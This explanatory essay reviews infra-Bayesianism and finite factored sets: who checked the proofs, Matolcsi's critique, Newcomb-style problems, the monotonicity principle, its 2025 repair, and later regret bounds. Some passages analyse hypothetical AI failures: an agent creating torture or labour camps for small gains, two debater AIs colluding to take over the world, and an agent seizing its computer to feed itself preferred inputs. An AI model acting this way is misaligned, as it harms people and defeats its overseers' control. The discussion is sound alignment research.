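Wache also gave a shortened form of the theorem, that two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent, and warned in a footnote that the full statement is more complicated. With the two fair coins, if X and Y are the factors, X and Z are independent but not orthogonal, so someone who had learned only the short version might think they had found a counterexample. The full theorem still holds because it is about *every* distribution that respects the factorization, and X and Z are no longer independent when the coins are biased.

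Even Wache, who followed the mathematics, did not establish what it was useful for. She wrote that she hadn't looked closely at specific uses of factored sets in alignment.

### Who has checked the proofs?

Most of the people who explained either theory had help from its authors. Shimi thanked Kosoy and Appel for answering all his questions, Gelb thanked Kosoy for suggestions and mathematical examples, and Garrabrant gave Wache feedback. Explaining a proof is a good way to find mistakes in it, so their work is a partial check. But a reader who relies on an author's answers may miss a gap that the author has missed too. Shimi said he wouldn't go through every proof, and Wache's guide doesn't prove the fundamental theorem.

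The clearest outside check on infra-Bayesianism came in 2025, when the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), a leading venue for the mathematics of machine learning, peer-reviewed and accepted *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025). The paper proves limits on how much reward an agent loses while it learns, and it fills 83 pages of the proceedings. A reader on LessWrong who asked for a gentler exposition was told to read the paper itself, because the first 13 pages explain all the results and the rest is proofs.

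Acceptance means that specialists found the results credible and worth publishing, but a referee may not have checked every line of the roughly 70 pages of proofs. Acceptance also doesn't cover the proofs that accompanied the 2020 posts, which the conference wasn't asked to judge.

The wording of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* probably helped. Its authors announced it on LessWrong as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory", but the published title uses "robust", a word that learning theorists already know. The paper's central definitions adapt ones from an established theory of how fast agents can learn, so referees could assess it without first working through the sequence that so many forum readers could not get through. This suggests that the original presentation was part of the problem, although the paper also covers a much narrower subject.

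The update rule also has support from outside alignment, since Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it in 1993 from a person's preferences between actions. But their derivation is not evidence for or against the other theorems in the sequence.

Garrabrant's paper appeared on arXiv, which screens submissions but doesn't send them to referees, and it names no journal or conference. But its main proof is short and uses standard algebra, so far more people are equipped to check it than to check the infra-Bayesian posts. Wache met a lot of scepticism about the two-bit example, in which the data show that X comes before Y, so she worked out the order again with causal graphs and reached the same answer. She did this as an outsider, before she became one of Garrabrant's co-authors on the 2024 restatement of the theory.

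Appel, who wrote up the infra-Bayesian proofs and worked on extending factored sets to infinite sets, is the person best placed to compare the two theories. Others in this small group are also connected. Demski co-wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant and then advertised for someone to explain Kosoy's theory, and Wache's guide and Matolcsi's review both came out of SERI MATS. When several members of the group think well of a theorem, they may be relying on one another's judgement.

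A proof assistant would avoid that problem, because it is a program, such as Lean, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. By 2026 AI systems could write long proofs in Lean's language, so this method takes much less work than it did when the two theories appeared. Finite factored sets would be easier to start with, because the basic theory is finite and the algebra is standard. For infra-Bayesianism, somebody who knows the theory well would first have to choose which version of the definitions to formalise.

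## What did close readers object to in infra-Bayesianism, and how were they answered?

Matolcsi's review of February 2023 is the fullest attempt by a newcomer to judge whether the theorems of infra-Bayesianism are worth having, which a proof assistant could not show even if it confirmed that they are correct. His main objections were not about mistakes in the mathematics. He thought that people who cared about the problems behind the theory should spend some time on them in their own way before reading the infra-Bayesian posts.

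He partly blamed the way he had chosen the subject. As a pure mathematician, he had picked the most mathematical approach to alignment available, and he had met others who had done so for the same reason. He compared himself to a man with a hammer looking for nails. He made an exception for Kosoy, who he thought would switch to programming or philosophy if she believed it would help more.

### Many definitions, few results

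Matolcsi found definitions, theory-building and some conjectures in the posts, but he very rarely found a desirable property that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents and could not be proved for AIXI. When he first opened the posts, he had assumed that the many formulas solved most of the problems stated at the beginning.

He added that their output was impressive given that only about two people had worked on these hard problems, and only for a few years. Kosoy had never claimed that one theory would solve every problem of embedded agency. He said she also agreed that there was no strong evidence yet that the framework would be especially fruitful.

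"Very rarely" is a fair description for early 2023. Infra-Bayesian agents did have one guarantee that Bayesian agents lack: they can learn from a hypothesis that is true but incomplete. But the guarantee holds only for learnable classes of hypotheses, and Kosoy and Appel had shown little about which useful classes are learnable, or how quickly. Their later regret bounds are directly relevant to this complaint.

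Matolcsi also doubted how useful the guarantee was. He accepted that infra-Bayesianism seemed to improve on classical learning theory, but suspected that an agent would need an unfeasibly detailed hypothesis to do well. In Kosoy's example of the even-numbered bits, a very short rule is enough because the agent can earn its reward on those bits alone. An agent that has to cross a city needs hypotheses that exclude, or at least limit, many possible disasters. Kosoy and Matolcsi had different intuitions about how long such a hypothesis would be, and the question is still open.

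One reader asked whether such a pessimistic agent would do worse than a Bayesian one in ordinary surroundings, where nothing is working against it. Matolcsi agreed that the agent was unnecessarily paranoid, but expected Kosoy to answer that Bayesianism isn't really an option, because nobody has the complete hypotheses it requires. That answer rules out the ideal Bayesian agent but leaves open which of two imperfect approximations would do better in practice.

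### Napoleon and the ideal agent

Kosoy's research assumes that capable systems will approximate some ideal that is simpler than they are. Matolcsi illustrated this with minimax, a method that considers every possible continuation of a game and assumes the best play from both sides. No computer could run it on a whole game of chess, but it is easy to reason about. One can prove that minimax won't fall for the scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate that catches beginners. One can then predict that Garry Kasparov and the chess program AlphaZero won't fall for it either, without knowing how his brain or its neural network works.

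Matolcsi used the example of Napoleon to question whether this kind of reasoning would be useful. He guessed that the first AI systems able to defeat humanity would be about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller put together, with an immense capacity to copy themselves. Napoleon followed his goals fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind in the face of evidence. Matolcsi allowed that Napoleon might even have resembled an infra-Bayesian agent more than a Bayesian one, since people often prepare for the worst. But he argued that knowing which kind of agent Napoleon resembled wouldn't have helped the British generals predict his movements, or helped his schoolteacher bring him up to be a peaceful citizen.

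The chess example works because the scholar's mate is only four moves deep, and any strong player sees that far. In a quiet position with forty moves to play, minimax gives little idea of what Kasparov will do. An ideal therefore helps predict a real agent only on questions where the agent is good enough to match it. AI systems should match it on more questions as they become more capable. Matolcsi's crux was whether they would match it on enough questions by the time they became dangerous, and he guessed that they wouldn't.

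Napoleon is also an unusually easy case for people without a theory, because the generals had human minds too and could ask themselves what they would do in his place. Matolcsi expected the first transformative AI to be much stranger than Napoleon and much harder to align, so people could not rely on this substitute for theory. He conceded that someone who saw no hope in other approaches could reasonably go back to studying ideal agents.

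Kosoy also hopes that researchers will build AI on principles they understand from the start, so she doesn't rely on today's systems resembling her ideal. Matolcsi thought that inscrutable training methods would produce a transformative system first. He also doubted that a mathematical theory of deep learning would help, because it would probably describe something very unlike an ideal agent, as a good theory of the human brain would. These are forecasts about AI, so more theorems about infradistributions would do little to settle them.

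### Traps and the cost of learning

Matolcsi thought the most serious problem with AIXI as a model of a real agent was traps, irreversible mistakes that make some environments impossible to learn. If its prior implies that every action except one may be fatal, AIXI repeats the safe action forever, because it could only discover its mistake by trying another. If its prior treats every action as safe, it tries everything and soon destroys itself. Kosoy had not designed infra-Bayesianism to deal with traps, and Matolcsi thought that would take a completely separate theory. Kosoy had some ideas for one but hadn't yet explored them.

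Kosoy has since sketched a way around the problem. She accepts that traps generally prevent an agent from learning which hypothesis about the physical universe is true. But an agent with ample computing power could still learn mathematical facts by running programs, as long as this has no significant side effects. It could then use those facts to plan about as well as its prior about the physical world allows. This seems sensible, but the agent would still rely on that prior to judge which actions are fatal, so whoever chooses the prior would have to deal with much of the difficulty.

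Learning is also slow, because an agent that can handle many kinds of situations needs many hypotheses, and the more it has, the longer it takes to find a good one. Matolcsi pointed out that infra-Bayesianism shares this problem with AIXI, though he didn't expect an early theory of ideal agents to solve it.

Partial hypotheses may help somewhat, because an infra-Bayesian agent needs to assume only that the universe has some simple properties that are easy to compute and worth exploiting. This is a good reason to look for a practical prior of this kind, but it doesn't provide one. In episode 14 of Filan's podcast, Kosoy said that the difficulty of finding a good policy would depend on the prior, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the general question was very much open.

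### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

Matolcsi was most enthusiastic about how the theory handles environments that predict the agent. The theory was meant to handle them from the start, and the introduction to Kosoy's first AXRP interview mentions them alongside non-realizability.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A very good predictor, Omega, offers a player an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and the player can take either the closed box alone or both. Omega has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever is inside, but the players who take only the closed box are the ones who leave with a million.

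In Newcomb's problem, worst-case reasoning alone leads to taking both boxes, because Murphy can always choose to leave the closed box empty. Kosoy and Appel's Nirvana trick adds a rule that sends a player to an imaginary state of infinite reward if Omega predicts their choice wrongly.

| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one, without the trick | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
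| Take both, without the trick | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take one, with the trick | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both, with the trick | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the trick, the player can count on an accurate prediction and takes one box.

The trick fails in a version where both boxes are transparent and Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the player, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Even if the player would do so, Murphy can choose the case in which Omega wrongly predicts the opposite and leaves the large box empty. The player never sees a full box, so cannot prove Omega wrong and reach Nirvana. The guaranteed value is $1,000, the same as for a player who would take both boxes.

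This version violates a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, a problem is pseudocausal if the agent's results don't depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising. A little randomness removes the difficulty, because if the large box is sometimes full whatever Omega predicted, every wrong prediction has some chance of exposure, and even a small chance of an infinite reward deters Murphy. Matolcsi therefore considered the failure relatively minor.

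#### Does the trick do any work?

A reader of the review thought the failure revealed a worse problem. The trick adds an infinite reward to certain cases so that the calculation ignores them, but one could just as well cross those cases out by hand. In this reader's view, "we just got out what we put in", and the mathematics only made the theory appear to contribute something.

Kosoy replied that the infinite reward was no longer necessary. The more general objects in her later work allow probabilities that add up to less than one, so a hypothesis can assign zero probability to the cases in which the predictor is wrong. This makes the method tidier, but it still excludes those cases, so it doesn't answer the objection.

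Her main answer was that a single round of Newcomb's problem is a poor test. The usual theories of rational choice assume that the agent already knows how its world works, whereas she wanted to know what an agent can learn. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays a game of this kind repeatedly will succeed in the original Newcomb's problem, but in other such games it sometimes fails to reach the best achievable reward. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches that reward if the game is pseudocausal.

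In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks for money if a coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, pays only those who would have paid on tails. An ordinary learner can do badly here. If it estimates the value of each action separately in each situation, it will learn that paying on tails always loses money, and it will stop paying. It will then stop winning on heads, but its estimates won't link the lost winnings to its refusal to pay.

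This is a good answer to the charge that the theory contributes nothing. In the one-off problem, the modeller tells the agent that Omega is accurate and the rest is arithmetic, whereas in the repeated problem the agent has to discover this itself and still end up with the right policy. But Kosoy was describing a standard for algorithms to meet, and she said that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm that learns at a good rate in the broad class of problems that includes counterfactual mugging. An agent can always try out whole policies at random and keep the best, but this ignores any pattern in the world and would be far too slow.

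In the version with transparent boxes, Kosoy leaned towards the view that an agent shouldn't be expected to succeed. She argued that an agent that sees something impossible under one of its hypotheses has to drop that hypothesis and act on the others, or it could never learn, so it can't also be required to keep acting on the hypothesis it dropped. Her critic thought that learning agents should find a way to solve such problems anyway. Kosoy suspected that this could be proved impossible, but she didn't have a proof. The critic concluded that they disagreed too deeply about philosophy for a close study of the theory to be worthwhile.

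Kosoy's husband then pointed out that she had misdescribed her own later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism. An agent built on it would leave the $1,000 behind in a repeated version of the transparent problem. She replaced her claim with a more contrived case, in which the agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. A physicalist agent that intends to press A may regard the version of itself that pressed B as "not really me", and so take both boxes.

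### What physicalism adds

Matolcsi had his most mixed feelings about infra-Bayesian physicalism, the 2021 extension of the theory. He found its questions more interesting than the other questions and more plausibly relevant to alignment. They arise because an agent like AIXI describes the world in terms of its own observations.

Kosoy gave Filan the example of an AI whose camera someone covers with a towel, turning every pixel black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that the ordinary laws of physics hold until all the pixels are black, and then one of the constants of nature changes. "All the pixels are black" is a very short description in the AI's own terms, so this hypothesis is barely more complicated than ordinary physics, and the AI gives it a substantial probability. A physicist would dismiss it at once, because picking out one camera and one towel in terms of particles and fields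 takes an enormously long description.

A physicalist agent has hypotheses about the universe as a whole and about the outputs of computations. To work out what it should expect to see, it looks for places where the universe runs the agent's source code. Suppose this program, given a red room as input, will raise either the left hand or the right. The agent compares how the universe would look in the two cases. If the universe would look different, it is running the program on that input, so the agent can expect to see a red room. If the universe would look the same, the agent has no such reason to expect one. An operation called the bridge transform makes this comparison for all computations at once.

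The agent's preferences are also about which computations the universe runs. Matolcsi liked that such preferences survive a change in the agent's model of the world. Suppose an AI that cares about people reads a chemistry textbook, and its new model contains only atoms. If its values referred to people as items in the old model, they no longer refer to anything, but values that refer to computations still do. Matolcsi took it as a good sign that a theory built for another purpose had produced this solution. But the theory also implies that a simulated experience is worth exactly as much as a real one, which made him uncomfortable. It would even be acceptable to simulate the moments of someone's life a thousand years apart, on different computers.

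Matolcsi also wondered whether any of this needed infra-Bayesianism, which made the mathematics so hard that even the simplest toy example was a huge struggle to calculate. Kosoy and Appel's physicalism does need it. According to the discussion of the original post, the bridge transform fails with ordinary probability distributions, treating more or less every program as always running. The transform depends on Knightian uncertainty about what a program will output. Somebody might still find a different construction that doesn't need infra-Bayesianism, as Matolcsi suggested.

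### Torture for ice cream

The most serious objection is to the monotonicity principle, under which an agent in the 2021 version of physicalism can never prefer that a computation not run. Kosoy told Filan that this was the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

The principle follows because the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, since physics may have some finer level, below quantum fields, at which the program runs unnoticed. Suppose someone assigns a value of −100 to a program that amounts to a person being tortured. The worst case is −100 whether or not the agent runs the program, since it may already be running somewhere, so the agent gains nothing by refusing. For a happy experience worth +100, the worst case is 0 if the agent does nothing and +100 if it runs the program, so the agent does better by running it.

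In effect, only good experiences count, and they count in full. In Matolcsi's example, an agent agrees to create a new person and torture him for a hundred years in order to get a child an ice cream.

Kosoy acknowledged this in the discussion of the original post. She explained that for such an agent, the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and creating another world, however terrible, can never make things worse. Someone asked how the framework could then describe humans, who can imagine fates worse than death. She replied, "The short answer is, I don't know", and then listed some possibilities. A year later, she still called this the strongest objection to physicalism and said that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

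The best defence Matolcsi heard from her was that the universe available to the agent is probably finite, so any region it fills with suffering is a region it can't fill with happiness. This might stop the agent from creating suffering for no reason, but not from creating suffering that is useful to it. Matolcsi pointed out that the agent would have no objection to enslaving everyone on Earth in labour camps if this let it build its space probes slightly faster and so reach more of the universe. It might also create a torture chamber in order to simulate the joy of rescuing someone from it. He said he would rather face an AI that killed everyone to make paperclips than one that couldn't regard anything as worse than non-existence.

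#### Is infra-Bayesianism itself to blame?

In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, Matolcsi argued that the problem was not limited to physicalism. He added one moral assumption, that torturing N perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way is less than N times as bad as torturing one. After all, a computer that double-checks every step of a simulation of torture is in a sense running it twice, but this hardly seems twice as bad as running it once.

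Suppose the badness of torture grows with the square root of the number of copies of a person being tortured. Torturing the first copy adds 1 unit of badness. If a trillion copies are already being tortured, another adds about 0.0000005. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, so it assumes that the insides of quarks are full of tortured copies of the person it is about to torture, and that one more makes almost no difference. It doesn't assume that the quarks are full of children eating ice cream, because that would make the world better.

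Kosoy answered that the argument works only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be happening somewhere unseen. Physicalism did allow this, because doing so gave the theory good mathematical properties that she thought might matter for learning. Infra-Bayesianism in general doesn't require it, and an agent whose hypotheses rule out torture chambers inside quarks would turn the deal down.

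She is right that the conclusion doesn't follow from infra-Bayesianism alone. But partial hypotheses were appealing because they let an agent leave open whatever it didn't know, and the insides of quarks are a natural thing to leave open. Matolcsi's example shows that an agent's ignorance about remote matters can distort its choices about nearby ones, so its designers would have to be careful about what they left open.

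Another reader objected to the pessimism itself. Expecting the worst makes sense where a random change usually does harm, as in a human body or a city, but not where things are already worse than random. A student who scores 0 on a test with five options per question would do better by guessing, and an explosion that clears part of a minefield is an improvement. The reader feared that an infra-Bayesian agent would have exactly the wrong instincts in a world that somebody had deliberately made terrible. This objection overstates the problem, because the agent is pessimistic only about what its hypotheses leave open, and one that had learned how mines work would want to clear them. The worry is more reasonable for a new agent that has learned very little.

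#### The repair

Matolcsi saw no way to remove the monotonicity principle without changing the whole machinery, and he considered infra-Bayesian physicalism basically a failed framework. He hoped someone would report within a year or two whether an alternative existed. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented one in April 2025. Its author credits the mathematics to Kosoy.

The original bridge transform allowed every possibility consistent with the agent's beliefs about physics, including that every program is running. The new one starts only from possibilities in which physics reveals as little as possible about the outputs of computations. As Kosoy put it informally, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. If nothing suggests that the torture program is running, the agent now values refusing at 0 and running the program at −100, so it refuses.

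When an agent narrows its beliefs about physics and computation, no new possibilities about what is running should appear. The old transform had this property, but the new one lacks it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a small counterexample. Suppose a program outputs either 1 or 2, and the agent knows nothing about how the output relates to the physical world. The new transform turns this ignorance into confidence that the two are unconnected. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the physical world does reveal the output, a possibility it had previously ruled out.

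The new transform no longer adds hidden computations itself, but quarks may still pose a problem. If an agent's hypothesis about physics doesn't specify what happens inside quarks, it could presumably allow for a physical process there that runs the torture program. Kosoy also thinks the old principle still reflects a real limit on learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

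Matolcsi's main reason for rejecting physicalism therefore no longer automatically applies to its current form, but his complaint about sparse results still holds. Kosoy told Filan that the original article proved no bounds on an agent's losses, and the 2025 post describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Researchers still have to define regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible.

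### An AI that acts on its creators' values

Kosoy's preferred alignment proposal, which she first called PreDCA and later Physicalist Superimitation, depends on physicalism. Roughly, the AI would search its model of the universe for the agents that created it, work out what they want, and act on their behalf.

Physicalism is meant to make each of these steps precise. The bridge transform identifies which programs the universe runs, and some of those programs are agents. All physicalist agents have preferences over computations, so it is easy to define what it means for an AI and its user to want the same outcome. The theory also measures an agent's intelligence by how rarely a random policy does at least as well as the agent's own. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the agent scores 10 bits. One can also use this measure to guess an agent's goal, by looking for a simple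 goal that the agent pursues much better than chance.

Kosoy has argued that physicalism makes some other safety proposals more dangerous. One is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and each tries to win. Under the monotonicity principle, two agents can't have exactly opposite preferences, because neither can want a computation not to run. Both debaters would do best to cooperate, take over the world, and then run each debater's program with an input saying that it had won. The 2025 repair presumably allows opposite preferences again, but an agent that cares only about its own inputs would still have an incentive to seize the computer and give itself the inputs it prefers.

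Matolcsi didn't look closely at the proposal, because he was extremely wary of putting a physicalist agent in charge of the universe. Even without the monotonicity principle, he didn't want an AI that worked out people's values and maximised them. He gave the example of Boltzmann brains, minds that might form by chance long after the stars have burned out. If an AI came to think that such minds mattered morally, he would want it to tell people its arguments and let them decide what to do.

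Kosoy answered that she wasn't proposing to build such a system on the current assumptions. She wanted to understand these questions far better first, and thought that working out the mathematics was usually a better way to do this than philosophical argument. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but doubted that anyone would ever understand such questions well enough for him to trust the machine. He also thought it unlikely, though perhaps not impossible, that anyone could prove that an AI would behave well in situations no human had imagined.

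### Can the theory guide practical systems?

Two years after the review, the question of practical use came up again under a short post by Demski. One commenter tried to imagine an implementation of infra-Bayesianism that could compete with large language models. They expected a partly justified change to how developers train such a model to act, or to the software around it, to make the model more cautious in unfamiliar situations. They thought few of the theorems would carry over and developers would mainly borrow a general pessimism about uncertainty. They also doubted that learning results for environments without traps would be relevant to building a safe agent out of a language model.

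Another participant thought this showed a lack of imagination. They suggested that a system could learn an explicit model of the world and plan with it, which might make its reasoning more transparent than training it directly on rewards would. They called the idea super speculative.

Kosoy rejected the starting point. She didn't usually see a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI, and she thought researchers needed a theory of agents before they could judge which routes were promising. She took information theory, which engineers use to design communication systems, as her model for such a theory. She thought it unlikely that any method would make much difference within two years, but more likely than not that more than fifteen years remained.

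She said she didn't want to speculate in public about rough implementations of infra-Bayesianism because doing so seemed "exfohazardous", meaning that the information could do harm if it spread beyond the people who already have it. She didn't elaborate, but a common worry in the field is that a good idea about learning would make AI more capable before anyone knew how to make it safe. The commenter accepted her answer and replied that the conversation then couldn't meaningfully progress.

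Her caution fits her other views, since anyone who believes that a theory describes how capable agents learn has reason to worry about who uses it first. But an outsider can't tell whether a researcher is holding back a good implementation or has only a vague idea of how one might work, so her silence shouldn't count as evidence either way. It does remove the easiest test of Matolcsi's objection about Napoleon, which would be to build something with the theory and see whether it helps. A trusted reviewer could examine the ideas in confidence, though nobody in the exchange suggested it. Other readers have to judge the theory's practical value by the theorems and algorithms its developers publish.

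## What has infra-Bayesianism proved or built since 2023?

In 2021 Kosoy told Filan to expect regret bounds for bandit problems and Markov decision processes. She and Appel had not yet published them when Matolcsi complained of sparse results in February 2023. Bounds for bandits followed in 2024, and bounds for Markov decision processes in 2025. In 2026 a group of students released what they describe as the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner.

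### Bandits with something left open

Learning theorists call the options in a bandit problem arms, after the levers on slot machines. In the stochastic version, each arm pays out according to a fixed probability distribution, while in the adversarial version, payoffs can change in any way from round to round. With infinitely many arms, the adversarial theory works only if the payoff varies regularly across arms, for instance as a linear function.

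Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), studied problems that fit neither version. The learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz supervised it at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In these problems, each arm has a credal set of distributions over outcomes. After the agent chooses an arm, Murphy can pick any distribution from that arm's set, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't know which credal set belongs to which arm. It has a class of hypotheses, each assigning a credal set to every arm, and one of them is true.

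In one of her examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and both roads cross a third road with its own traffic. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are constant, and the city can learn them. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and may change abruptly when a red light passes a certain length. A hypothesis therefore specifies the two averages but not the split.

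Suppose the beach light is red for 30 seconds in every 60, and the cinema light for 40 seconds in every 80. Half the drivers on each road meet a red light, so the average wait is 7.5 seconds on the beach road and 10 seconds on the cinema road. In the worst case everyone goes to the cinema, so the city can guarantee leisure drivers only that their average wait won't exceed 10 seconds. Kosoy again measures regret against the best guarantee that any choice offers.

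Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound". It is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves open:

1. Among the hypotheses that still fit the data, find the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward.
2. Choose that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly, until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow down the remaining hypotheses substantially.
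3. Discard the hypotheses that don't fit this average, allowing for a margin of error, and start again.

The optimism is safe because the agent benefits either way. If the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis, the agent earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees, which is no less than what the true hypothesis guarantees. If they don't fit, the agent can rule the chosen hypothesis out.

#### What the bounds depend on

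After N rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors and a smaller term, the regret of IUCB is at most proportional to

R × (1/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N.

D_Z is the number of dimensions of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent equations that each hypothesis imposes on the outcomes. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound, so there can be infinitely many. The bound on total regret grows with √N, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret per round to about a tenth.

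S is the sine of the shallowest angle at which any hypothesis in the class meets the boundary of the space of probability distributions. With three possible outcomes, this space is a triangle, and a hypothesis that imposes one equation picks out the part of a straight line inside it. The worst case for the agent is usually at one end of this segment. A small error in locating the line moves that end only slightly if the line meets the side of the triangle steeply, but can move it a long way if the angle is shallow, so the agent then needs far more data to know what an arm guarantees.

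The other parameter, R, is like a condition number in numerical analysis. It is large when a difference between two hypotheses can be barely detectable with one arm but matter a great deal with another.

Both parameters are harmless in some natural cases. Suppose an outcome unfolds in n steps, and each hypothesis fixes the probabilities of some steps given the earlier ones and leaves the other steps open. Then S is 1, its best possible value, and R is at most 4n. Kosoy gives the example of a doctor who adjusts a patient's drugs every month. Studies have largely worked out how two symptoms respond to treatment, but a third is unpredictable.

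She also proved lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat. If a regret bound is √N times a function of 1/S, that function must grow at least roughly as fast as the square root of 1/S. The corresponding function of R must grow at least as fast as the cube root of R. So the problem's difficulty does depend on both parameters, though perhaps less strongly than her upper bound suggests. An older result by Dani, Hayes and Kakade shows that regret must also grow at least in proportion to D_Z.

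Her upper bound covers hypotheses that state equations, such as "the average number of trips is 400", but not ones that state inequalities, such as "the average is at least 400". Another of her results shows that for one family of inequalities in D dimensions, regret has to grow at least about as fast as N raised to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1). With 11 dimensions the power is already 0.8, and as the power approaches 1, the average loss per round hardly shrinks. This is awkward because people's partial knowledge often consists of inequalities.

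#### What was new in the thesis

Earlier theory had no comparable guarantee for infinitely many arms whose payoffs vary irregularly. The thesis also improves on the regret bound that O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband had proved for repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs, which grows with √N. Kosoy showed that regret can grow with only the logarithm of N if every false hypothesis that would lead the agent to a worse arm makes clearly different predictions about that arm.

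This improvement is of limited use because the new bound contains the number of pairs of moves raised to the power 17/3. If each player has ten possible moves, that factor is about 200 billion, and the bound guarantees nothing until they have played at least that many rounds. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the thesis contains no experiments. For ordinary linear bandits, a special case, her general bound was worse than one already known because it grew with the square of the dimension rather than linearly.

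### From bandits to sequences of decisions

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* fixes this last problem and extends the theory to agents whose actions affect what happens next. Appel and Kosoy started from the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure that Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for models that assign a single distribution to each action.

The idea is that an agent who doesn't know which model is right should choose actions that either bring high reward or help it find out. Some models are so close to the agent's current estimate of how the world behaves that its actions would hardly tell them apart from the estimate. The worst-case loss of a mixture of actions is the reward the agent would lose if the worst of these models were true. The coefficient is the smallest worst-case loss that any mixture can achieve, and it depends on a number ε that sets how close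 to the estimate a model must be to be considered. If the coefficient shrinks quickly as ε shrinks, the problem is easy to learn.

Appel and Kosoy changed three things so that this would work for sets of distributions:

- **Distance runs in one direction.** If the estimate says that a coin lands heads with probability 0.4, and a model says only that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45, the distance from the estimate to the model is zero. Nothing the estimate predicts could count against the model.
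- **The agent's reward comes from the estimate.** The original definition uses the reward that the model predicts. A model that is a set predicts only a worst case, and the real world may be kinder than that.
- **The cut-off is soft.** In the original, a model is either close enough to count or it isn't. In the new "fuzzy" coefficient, a model whose squared distance is twice the limit still counts at half weight. Without this change, Appel and Kosoy couldn't guarantee anything about models just beyond the limit.

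They also designed an algorithm that works like a prediction market to produce the agent's estimates. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some initial wealth, who bets against the market's odds when they conflict with the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The odds therefore can't contradict a true hypothesis for long, because its bettor would reliably profit and eventually have more than that total.

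One extra bettor, the pessimist, profits whenever the market's prediction of reward is too high. Suppose a true hypothesis says that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the market's prediction stays at 0.9. That prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the bettor representing the hypothesis has no reason to bet against it. The pessimist's bets correct the overestimate. Appel and Kosoy took the market idea partly from work by Garrabrant and colleagues on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

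#### The main results

Under the general theorem, regret over T rounds is at most 2T times the fuzzy coefficient, plus terms for the market's overestimates and for a small chance of failure. The ε in the coefficient depends on how accurate the estimates are.

A partial converse holds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* defines a problem as learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than T raised to a power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, the problem isn't learnable. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good enough estimates are possible, the problem is learnable. This is the closest result so far to a general answer about which classes of partial hypotheses an agent can learn, a question Kosoy and Appel had said little about when Matolcsi wrote. But it gives only a rough idea of how fast regret grows.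 If the coefficient shrinks like the square root of ε, the theory shows only that regret grows somewhere between T^(1/2) and T^(3/4), even ignoring estimation error.

For the linear problems from Kosoy's thesis, the new bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space rather than its square, so with ten dimensions it is about ten times smaller.

The other application is to robust Markov decision processes, in which Murphy chooses each next state and reward from a set. The agent plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. The best earlier bound on regret was H² × (SAT²)^(1/3), and the new one is H × √(S³AT). The extra factor of H in the earlier bound reflects a different assumption about the size of the rewards. The new bound improves on the earlier one by growing with T^(1/2) instead of T^(2/3), but it grows faster with the number of states. Ignoring constants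 and logarithms, it is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷ × A, which is 100 million episodes for ten states and ten actions.

These hypotheses can include inequalities, which caused a lot of trouble in the bandit setting. Here the numbers of states and actions are finite, and the bound depends on them.

The agent is compared with a worst-case guarantee, which is a weaker benchmark than the best policy in hindsight. An earlier result shows that for some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. The worst-case benchmark can still be demanding, because several hypotheses can be true at once, some more informative than others. An agent with low regret on all the true hypotheses earns about as much as the best guarantee that any of them offers, or more. This partly answers the reader who feared that an infra-Bayesian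 agent would be needlessly pessimistic in ordinary surroundings.

#### Does the charge of few results still hold?

Matolcsi's criticism no longer holds in its original form. Researchers have now proved learning rates for agents that have no complete model of their environment, in settings where earlier theory had weaker bounds or none. Kosoy's 2021 expectation came true after three or four years.

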